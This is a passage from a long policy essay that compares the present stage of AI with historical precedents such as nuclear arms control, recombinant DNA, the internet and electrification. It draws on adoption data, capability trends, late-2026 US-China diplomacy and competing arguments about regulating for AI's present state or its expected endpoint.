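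Neither a mature technology nor a favourable political period was enough to secure an agreement. In the agreements that succeeded, the superpowers gave up little they still wanted. Neither had stationed bombs in space, and both were content for other countries to have no nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union evidently disagreed, since it signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a programme, which the convention had no inspectors to detect.

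A technology's newness can make agreement easier or harder. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists states' wish to stay flexible early in a technology's adoption as one obstacle to agreement. That wish was weak for bombs in orbit, which had few obvious advantages over missiles on the ground. It is likely to be strong for AI, because both Washington and Beijing expect a great deal from it. Perry World House thinks people overstate this and similar obstacles, because armed forces absorb AI far more slowly than companies improve it, which leaves time for an agreement to be useful. That seems right for rules about how armies use AI, but it is less reassuring for limits on training new models, since a company can use a new model the day it is finished.

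The three agreements are also weaker evidence than they look, closer to one observation than to three, because the same two governments led the negotiations for all of them and each success made the next one easier. The chemical weapons talks failed in the same years, and someone who had started with them instead of the Outer Space Treaty would have been less impressed by the period.

### A similar stage in different decades

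The second check compares roughly the same stage in different decades. In 1975 biologists had had a simple method for joining DNA for about two years, and in 2015 they had been able to edit genes in human cells with CRISPR for about as long. Both times a group that included Berg and Baltimore asked colleagues to hold back. Everyone whose work was visible complied in the 1970s, but He Jiankui did not in 2018.

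The decade seems to have mattered. By 2015 there were far more biologists, in more countries, with more money to be made. American biologists in the 1970s also faced scrutiny from their neighbours. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and asked for regular inspections of the city's laboratories, which went beyond the federal rules. Groups in Ann Arbor, Madison, Princeton, Berkeley and elsewhere worked out their own rules. This scrutiny helps explain why laboratories followed the rules, but not why they observed the pause, which had ended before the Cambridge board first met.

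The comparison is not entirely fair because the two appeals had to last for different lengths of time. The pause that began in 1974 lasted about seven months. Nobody had produced an edited baby within seven months of the public appeal of March 2015 either, and He Jiankui's twins were born more than three years after it. If Berg had asked for a pause without an end date, someone might well have broken it by 1978.

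The stages don't quite match either. Recombinant DNA was the beginning of genetic engineering, whereas CRISPR was a new tool in a field about forty years old, and fertility clinics already knew how to implant an embryo. With only two cases, the choice of starting date is enough to reverse the result. A researcher who dates gene editing from 1973 instead of 2013 would call 2015 a late stage and take the same events as evidence that maturity matters.

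Together, the checks give some reason to think that politics has more influence on whether rivals agree, while the technology has more influence on what they can agree to and whether anyone can enforce an agreement. The checks probably don't justify much more confidence than that.

### Neustadt and May's questions

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history in decisions. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommend separating what is known about the present situation from what is unclear or presumed. Anyone who then uses a past case should write down its similarities to and differences from the present before drawing lessons from it. This helps mostly by slowing people down, because an analogy tends to suggest a conclusion before they have checked how well it fits.

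They also recommend asking when the story began. In 1979 the Carter administration announced it had discovered a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and demanded a change. The brigade had been there since the early 1960s. If officials had first asked how long it had been there, they could have avoided an embarrassing crisis.

Aidinoff and Kaiser give similar advice about AI. They think commentators too often rely on a single episode, usually the Manhattan Project or Asilomar, and would get a better idea of the realistic options by comparing AI with several and noting where each fails to fit. But Neustadt and May's method is more useful for the problem of dates, because someone making two lists has to decide whether each item is about the technology or about the times.

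### The diplomacy of late 2026

In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

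Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

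Lonergan traces the talks back further than September, when coverage of these meetings can suggest they began. China published a position paper on the risks of military AI in 2021, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Viewed over that longer period, the talks look like a slow conversation that has continued through a change of president, and the November understanding widens an existing one. But in five years they have not produced any limits.

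The most obvious likeness between 1946 and 2026 is the belief that one country could win outright. In both cases the rivals had also been wartime allies, and the September list mentions that China and the United States fought on the same side. But in 1946 the alliance was recent and falling apart, whereas in 2026 mentioning it is a courtesy between leaders whose relations are improving. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The leading power proposed international control in 1946 but opposes it in 2026. On the day he met Xi, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

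The politics of 1963 are closer to today's. That June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line, and two months later they signed a treaty banning some nuclear tests. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have likened the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control because they have no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. By that standard, the United States and China have a counterpart to the 1963 direct line but not to the treaty.

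Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that many people compare the two, but no AI incident has brought Washington and Beijing close to war. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to start talking regularly before that happens. That would be an improvement on the 1960s, when the crisis came first, although it's hard to know whether governments will take the channel seriously if they haven't been through a crisis.

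Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In 1963 everyone knew what a nuclear attack was, but an AI incident could be anything from a chatbot's error to an attack on a power grid. This difference has more to do with technology than with politics, because warmer relations would still leave it unclear which incidents count as serious.

In 1968 both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states, and a similar shared interest is harder to find today. The closest thing in the recent talks is a line in China's September account, quoted by Lonergan, that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That might grow into a shared interest in keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists. But some arms control depended on rivals accepting parity, and Daley doubts that they would do so in an AI race.

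Arms control institutions were also growing in the 1960s, whereas Perry World House describes a system now in decline, with no successor to New START, an NPT review conference that ended in May 2026 without consensus, and three major nuclear powers instead of two. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three countries' leaders, and their declaration covered nuclear risk reduction, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026).

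Britain wants something broader. In September, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, first offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts check developers' work, and that AI serves the public good and is kept from bad actors.

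Burnham supports his case with a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thinks AI tools probably enabled. The attack is much weaker visible evidence of danger than a destroyed city. His compact would also require far less than the plans of 1946 did, since no country would have to hand over its laboratories or disarm first. The dispute over who would move first, which ruined those plans, is therefore a poor guide to whether his compact could succeed.

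A better comparison is Britain's part in the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones in 1968 and put forward a draft in 1969, but the treaty became possible only after Nixon had renounced biological weapons and the Soviet Union, in 1971, had stopped insisting that the treaty cover chemical weapons too. A middle-sized country can have a text ready for when the large powers want one. Burnham can do that in 2027, but Trump's position in November gives little reason to think that the large powers will want one that year.

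## Working out how far along AI is

Someone who has separated a technology's maturity from the politics around it still has to judge how mature AI is. The simplest way is to count years from a starting event, or time zero, and AI has several plausible ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2012 researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and most of the field soon switched to their approach. So in late 2026 AI is four, nine or fourteen years old, depending on the event chosen.

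### Counting the years

The table counts the same number of years from the first use of nuclear weapons in 1945, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and the first simple method for joining DNA in 1973.

| AI's time zero | Nuclear weapons | Internet | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 (4 years) | 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 1999: the dot-com boom nears its peak, and US policy is hands-off | 1977: the NIH rules are about a year old, and laboratories follow them |
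| Transformer, 2017 (9 years) | 1954: fallout from an American hydrogen bomb hits a Japanese fishing boat; the IAEA does not exist yet | 2004: the boom has collapsed, and Facebook opens at Harvard | 1982: the US approves insulin made by bacteria |
| Image recognition, 2012 (14 years) | 1959: the IAEA is two years old, and test-ban talks are under way | 2009: Facebook passes 300 million users | 1987: a company sprays modified bacteria on a Californian strawberry patch, the first approved release outdoors |

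Moving AI's starting date back ten years changes the comparable stage of nuclear history from the start of the arms race to the test-ban talks. But even someone who is sure that AI is four years old will find conflicting precedents. Governments had agreed on nothing about nuclear weapons four years into the nuclear age, whereas biologists had working rules at the same stage of their technology.

Part of the trouble is that these starting points are different kinds of event. ChatGPT was a product, whereas the 1973 method was a laboratory technique that led to no approved drug until 1982. Counting four years from that drug instead gives 1986, when the Reagan administration settled which agencies would regulate biotechnology. Another option is to compare methods with methods, counting from the transformer for AI, the discovery of fission in 1938 for nuclear technology and the publication of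 TCP/IP in 1974 for the internet. AI today then corresponds to 1947 for nuclear technology and 1983 for the internet. The nuclear date moves by only two years but the internet date moves by sixteen, because physicists went from fission to a bomb in seven years, while the internet took about twenty to reach the public.

Choosing similar events helps, but it can't make a year of AI development equivalent to a year of another technology's. It is better to measure AI's progress in several ways and ignore its age.

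### Five measures of maturity

Capability is what the best systems can do. The best-known figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, this "time horizon" was four minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That is roughly a 600-fold increase in under four years. The largest nuclear explosion grew 400- to 500-fold in the seven years from 1945 to 1952, though the two units have nothing in common. The nuclear increase levelled off after 1961 because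 armies had little use for anything bigger.

The horizon is a rough measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its older set of tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of one work week might therefore really be two days or more than two weeks. Equal jumps in the horizon also don't represent equal progress, since Nguyen and Fithian find that the tenfold increase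 from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Models are also much better at some kinds of work than others. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or across countries. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than the early internet had. Kevin Werbach made this comparison in Government Technology when ChatGPT had fewer users. A survey by a technology trade association found that 75 percent of US adults have used generative AI and 30 percent use it every day (Wham 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*). Other surveys find less frequent use. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US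 adults has more than doubled* reports that 19 percent used AI at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8 percent in March. Figures in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* imply that about 15 percent use it daily.

Figures for businesses differ even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41 percent of workers used it for their jobs. According to TechInformed, the note also cites a survey of executives in which 78 percent of the labor force works at firms that have adopted AI. The surveys differ in their questions and respondents, and large firms, which employ most workers, probably adopt first. Someone could honestly call AI rare or nearly universal in business, depending on which figure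 they chose.

The third measure is the number and kind of developers. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can train models near the frontier. They are about as few as the states that had nuclear weapons between 1949 and 1964, which grew from two to five, but unlike those states, they are private companies with customers. Thousands of others adapt models that anyone can download. If they count as developers too, AI looks more like the web in the late 1990s, when almost anyone with some skill could start a site.

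Demonstrated harm covers only harm that has already happened, not harm that people expect. Parents have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had long conversations with chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. These harms are serious, but AI has caused nothing like the destruction of a city. On this measure, AI is somewhere past the internet of 1988, when the Morris worm struck, and well short of nuclear technology at the end of 1945.

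The last measure is existing rules, counting only those that are binding and enforced. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California passed a law that year requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal law on AI, and no treaty limits what anyone may train. AI is therefore more regulated than the internet was in 1995, but it has no equivalent of the international inspectors that nuclear technology had from 1957.

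If nuclear technology were the only comparison, AI today would match the period before August 1945 in harm, between 1949 and 1964 in the number of leading developers, and before 1957 in international rules. No nuclear date would match AI's diffusion.

### Adoption compared with computers and the internet

The most careful comparison of diffusion is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). They survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online each time and weight the responses to match the government's monthly labor survey. In 1984 the government began asking workers in that survey whether they used a computer for their job. The economists ask almost the same question about generative AI, so they can compare answers forty years apart.

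*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (St. Louis Fed, 2024) measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. By August 2024, almost 40 percent of respondents used generative AI. The internet took about five years to reach that level and the PC about twelve. Generative AI's faster adoption came mainly from use outside work. At work, 27 percent used generative AI after two years, compared with 25 percent who used computers after three.

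The final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, revised the estimate of overall use in late 2024 to 45 percent. It also described adoption at work as faster than the PC's, whereas the working paper had called it as fast. In the second quarter of 2026, the economists' quarterly series for overall use, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, reached 61.8 percent, and their series for workers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, reached 45.2 percent.

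The August 2026 figures in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* are lower, at 60.8 percent overall and 40.5 percent at work. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that people spent 6.3 percent of work hours using generative AI in May, and the tracker's August figure is 5.3 percent. Use at work may have fallen over the summer, but it is too early to say that adoption is declining. The tracker also gives a figure of about 44 percent for work use in August, and 40.5 percent is close to the spring figure from Poleg, who says "nearly four in ten" had used it for work in the past week.

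The choice of start date also affects these comparisons. The economists chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then would make the PC's early spread look slower, which would strengthen the economists' finding that AI has spread faster.

A reader can avoid having to decide when AI began by matching levels of use instead of years. By overall use, AI today is near the internet of 2002, when about 60 percent of Americans used it, and near the PC of the late 1990s. By use at work, AI is near the PC of about 1992.

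But the economists warn that equal rates of adoption need not mean equal benefits, because trying a free chatbot costs much less than buying a computer. Bick, Blandin and colleagues later called adoption "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). People use AI for a great many tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI. Hours of use would better show how much AI has changed work, but the government did not ask about hours in 1984, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

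### Sales takeoff and the electric motor

Marketing researchers have another way to avoid choosing an invention date. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) lines up household products by takeoff, the year when their sales suddenly jump. A product that sells very little can double its sales without having taken off, so the paper defines takeoff as the first year in which percentage sales growth crosses a threshold that is higher for products with lower sales. This rule identifies the right year for over 90 percent of the product types studied.

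On average, 16 types of product introduced after the Second World War took off six years after launch, when 1.7 percent of the market had bought one and the price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level. Products introduced before the war took 18 years. Products the same number of years past launch could therefore be at quite different stages in 1920 and 1970, which is a good reason to distrust the table of dates above.

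ChatGPT took off within weeks of its launch. If AI's introduction is instead dated to 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, takeoff came about two years later. Growth stayed fast, with the share of Americans using ChatGPT weekly rising from 10 percent to 30 percent in about six months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. AI is now about four years past takeoff, which again corresponds to roughly 1999 for the internet.

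The method works less well for chatbots than it did for refrigerators. ChatGPT was free, so falling prices can't explain its takeoff. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, argue that sales take off when new firms enter and quality improves, but ChatGPT took off before its main rivals had released anything comparable. The method doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, which were never sold to consumers.

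The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, compared computers with electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. He observed that the first memory chips and microprocessors had appeared around 1970, about as long before 1990 as the light bulb (1879) and the first power stations (1881) were before 1900. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78 percent by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

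The delay occurred because factory owners at first used a large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor and they could arrange the floor around the flow of work, but that often required a new building. Companies that give their staff a chatbot and change nothing else may be making the same mistake.

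David's parallel also depends on counting from 1970. If he had counted from 1946, when the US Army unveiled the electronic computer ENIAC, computers would have been 44 years old in 1990. The equivalent year for electricity is about 1923, when it was already raising productivity in factories. American productivity growth picked up from about 1995, which suggests that 1970 was the better choice, but nobody could have known that in 1990.

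Shares are a better guide here too. AI is used in 5.3 percent of work hours, which is roughly electric motors' share of mechanical power soon after 1899. The comparison is crude because hours and power are different measures. Motors took about fifteen years to reach that share, but AI took less than four.

### Why growth doesn't show how much is left

New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears a ceiling. Someone who knew the ceiling could tell how far along AI is, but the early part of the curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

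A common formula for such a curve is L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and m is the midpoint, when growth is fastest. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to exponential growth. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves this early part almost unchanged. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a ceiling a thousand times higher would put the midpoint only three years later. A small error in the data can therefore cause a very large error in estimates of how far AI still has to go.

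Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, showed how easily this happens. In February 2026 they fitted an S-curve to METR's data and estimated that the midpoint had passed in June 2025. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the time horizon, which was around two hours in June 2025, could at most double after that. By November 2026 it was about a work week. METR had changed its tasks, but that could not explain such a large increase. The curve was not meant as a forecast, and they were right that the data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

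They also suggested why a plateau might be hard to predict. If overall capability is the product of several techniques, each with its own S-curve, a new technique can take over as an old one levels off. Progress then looks exponential until new techniques stop arriving. Progress had not slowed by late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a set of benchmarks have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the cause is uncertain.

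Adoption is easier to place on a curve because it can't exceed 100 percent. Overall use of AI in the United States rose by about ten percentage points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, as it had in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Such steady growth is typical of the middle of an S-curve, but the final level could be 70 percent or 95 percent. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes on marketing, says that the classic models need peak sales for stable estimates, and adds that "if you have the peaks, you don't need the model". A fall in sales doesn't prove that they have peaked, because many products slump for several years after takeoff and then recover.

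### Several stages at once

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces a new model, from innovation, which turns it into a useful tool, and diffusion, in which its use spreads. According to Jotwell's summary of their view, most advances in generative AI so far count as invention, and diffusion is still distant. The claim about diffusion is hard to accept for chatbots, which most American adults now use, but it is probably right about law firms or hospitals reorganising their work around AI. In a lecture, Narayanan matched each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks for new methods, studies of whether products help people, surveys for early adoption and economic statistics for later changes. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence that invention has gone far, but it is little evidence of innovation or diffusion.

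Frontier training is the part of AI that most resembles nuclear technology between 1949 and the late 1950s. A few rivals are improving quickly, their facilities are expensive, and no international body inspects them. Consumer AI products are closer to the internet between 2002 and 2007, with a huge number of users, free services and growing complaints about their effects on children.

Military uses fit neither description. Perry World House found that armies adopt AI more slowly than companies improve it. But Israel has already used AI to help find targets in Gaza, and Ukraine and Russia both fly drones that can steer themselves to a target in the last part of an attack. People have died in these attacks, so military AI is further along in demonstrated harm than most civilian uses, even though many armed forces have barely started using it.

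A senator who wants to limit AI chip exports is therefore dealing with a technology at a different stage from a senator who wants to protect children from chatbots, and each may be right to choose a different precedent. Choosing a precedent is harder for Marsha Blackburn's proposal of a single federal rulebook for AI, because a precedent from any one date will suit only some of its provisions.

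## Matching AI's present state or its expected endpoint

A government can judge today's AI correctly and still choose the wrong precedent, because AI may change a great deal before the government's rule takes effect. Matching a precedent to AI's present state doesn't account for that change, and usually leads to modest rules against known harms. Matching one to what people expect AI to become usually leads to treaties, deterrence or a deliberate slowdown.

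### The case for the present

Researchers can check claims about today's AI by testing a model, and a court can hear evidence about what a chatbot told a teenager. Nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so rules written for one rest on guesses. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of a government guessing badly. Congress passed it to get ahead of home taping, but the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock think the hands-off policy towards the early internet has aged better.

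In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Failures like that make hospitals cautious, which gives regulators time to react.

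Narayanan and Kapoor's most important argument is that drastic measures would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but if none ever arrives, the limit will have reduced competition and left many products dependent on the same few models. A flaw in one model would then affect every product built on it, much as worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. Only the staff of those few companies would have the access needed to study the models' safety. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather start with measures that help whether or not superintelligence arrives, such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against attacks.

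This position also relies on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor call "normal technology" partly a prediction, and the world they describe has far more advanced AI than today's. A senator who argues for light rules because AI has done little serious harm so far is assuming that it will continue to do little while the rules are in force.

Slow adoption also protects people from some dangers better than others. In a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. A hospital may take ten years to adopt AI, but criminals can use AI against it now. For this danger, Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on the argument that defenders can use the same tools and often have better access to the systems under attack. They admit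 that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk unless governments invest in defending them.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that advanced AI will spread slowly, and says its strongest reply to them is its forecasting work as a whole. Both sides are making predictions, and they differ mainly on how much the future will resemble the past.

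### The case for the endpoint

People who choose a historical comparison to match AI's expected endpoint worry most about systems that nobody has built yet, and they doubt that governments can wait until those systems exist to act. Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules for now, but they agree that governments need time to prepare. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so governments that begin only once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

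Rules that fit the present can also be out of date within months. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. As Winter and Bullock recount, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model the following January after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes a similar problem with the EU's AI Act, whose drafters twice had a reasonable picture of AI that soon went out of date. They first aimed at particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models when chatbots took off. Those rules counted the computing that went into training, but developers soon began to get better results by letting models compute for longer while answering.

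*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal for deterrence on the mature stage of nuclear weapons. It argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. Each power should therefore threaten to sabotage any such project, by covert means or cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Yet its introduction puts AI "at a similar stage" to early nuclear science, which came decades before mutual assured destruction was possible.

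Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics who think it is too early for AI deterrence. They say that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That's true, but no government could have acted on the idea then, because nobody had discovered fission. They are more convincing when they say they use the nuclear parallel mainly to explain the proposal. Cold War deterrence relied on retaliation after an attack, whereas theirs relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme.

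Their proposal depends heavily on AI's present state. They think sabotage would work because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. These conditions may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But AI companies also have to protect themselves from thieves, and some of the same measures would keep out saboteurs.

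The AI Futures Project's Plan A is also based on AI's expected endpoint, but proposes reaching it slowly. The project thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, so the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries then take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s they jointly raise a ceiling on AI's capabilities. They pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of human geniuses, use those systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, and build one in about 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to stretch a development that might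 otherwise take a year over roughly a decade.

The plan draws on how arms control agreements end, as well as how they begin. Astral Codex Ten notes that the agreements limiting American and Russian long-range weapons lasted a few decades before they lapsed, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The two countries in the plan would therefore need to finish what they wanted to do within a decade or two. Delay would also give a cheat more time to use hidden chips, and better hardware would eventually let small groups train dangerous models.

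The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but doesn't expect governments to follow it. The case for the plan depends on the date of 2030. If superintelligence is forty years away, the two countries will have built the most intrusive inspection system in history long before they need it, and it may well have collapsed by then. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the argument is wrong if AI will produce only some impressive gadgets in the 2040s.

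### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time people know what harm the technology does, businesses and habits depend on it, and change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Congress's handling of social media is a familiar example.

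People who choose a historical stage that matches AI's present state argue that if nobody can yet foresee the harm, a strict rule will probably target the wrong thing. Those who match AI's expected endpoint emphasise the danger of acting too late. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), the Arms Control Association describes a new initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and experts to shape technology "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints".

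*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the dilemma to the "pacing problem", legal institutions' inability to keep up with technical change. The two problems together are worse than either alone. If a technology develops slowly, people may have several years when they understand the harm and can still prevent it easily. With AI, that period could be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law.

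Collingridge thought people could deal with the dilemma by adapting their rules to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests either keeping rules flexible or trying to predict as early as possible what futures a technology might bring. Flexible rules suit people who choose a historical stage to match AI's present state, and early prediction suits those who match its expected endpoint.

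Staying flexible is difficult because rules become entrenched too. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. Waiting to regulate doesn't keep every option open, because a lenient early rule, such as Section 230 for websites, creates companies that depend on it, just as a strict one creates dependent officials and consultants.

Legislators' ignorance about AI is also uneven. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, observes that AI mostly speeds up or transforms activities that existing law covers, whereas spaceflight and the early internet opened new territory. Legislators understand fraud, for example, even when it involves a chatbot. They know least about the systems that worry people who choose comparisons to match AI's expected endpoint.

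### How well people have forecast AI

Matching AI's expected endpoint requires some ability to forecast AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but expecting their six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have worked quite well.

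Some of the errors were large. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

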